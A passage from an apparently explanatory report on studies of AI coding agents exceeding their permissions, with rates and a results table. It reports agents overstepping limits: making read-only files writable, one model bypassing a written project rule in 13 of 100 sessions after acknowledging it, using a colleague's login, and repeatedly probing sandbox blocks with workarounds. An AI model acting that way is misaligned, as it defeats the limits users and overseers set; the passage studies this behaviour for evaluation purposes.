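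The averages are low despite the very high rate for read-only files because the judge considered most of those bypasses minor. A file may be read-only by accident, and an agent that makes it writable may be treating the setting as a fault to repair. To test this, Lim and Neo repeated the situation with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection completely. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 sessions, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule in its reasoning before looking for a way past it. Stating the boundary made this test more informative because it separated models that had misread the situation from one that sometimes disregarded a rule it had read.

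These rates apply only once a session has reached the situation being tested, so they don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary sessions. The rate for the colleague's login is probably too low even for that situation, because some agents never came across the login. The rate for questions includes trivial edits. A person who reviewed ten of those verdicts disagreed with three, all about changes to comments or documentation. All the original sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the tested models was a Claude model, and a model may behave differently when it continues another model's work.

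### When the system enforces the limits

Agents that encounter a read-only file tend to treat it as an obstacle to their task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the operating system enforces such limits and the agent can't remove them. They ran 12 models, each in a harness, on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest settings, an agent could reach only approved websites, couldn't change most of the file system and had no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these restrictions, so they discovered the limits only through error messages.

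The study therefore measures how much restrictions hinder agents, not how often agents exceed their scope. An attempt to reach a blocked website isn't evidence of overreach if the agent couldn't have known the site was off limits.

The restrictions made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. A third of the runs with complete records hit at least one block. Agents rarely gave up after a block.

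| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | No restrictions | Strictest restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Agents that hit the network limit kept trying, averaging 10.5 blocked requests per run. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least (7.1 points), but its average cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%.

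Users often want an agent to persist. Davidovich and colleagues closely read the restricted runs for two of the tasks and found that the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds that the restrictions allowed, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't download it. Persistence is risky when the user has a limit in mind that is neither stated nor enforced, because nothing then stops the agent from using a workaround that goes too far.

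Explaining the restrictions might reduce the wasted attempts. Davidovich and colleagues did not test this, but in Zheng and colleagues' database experiments, the small models rarely repeated a blocked write once the error message specified which condition had failed.
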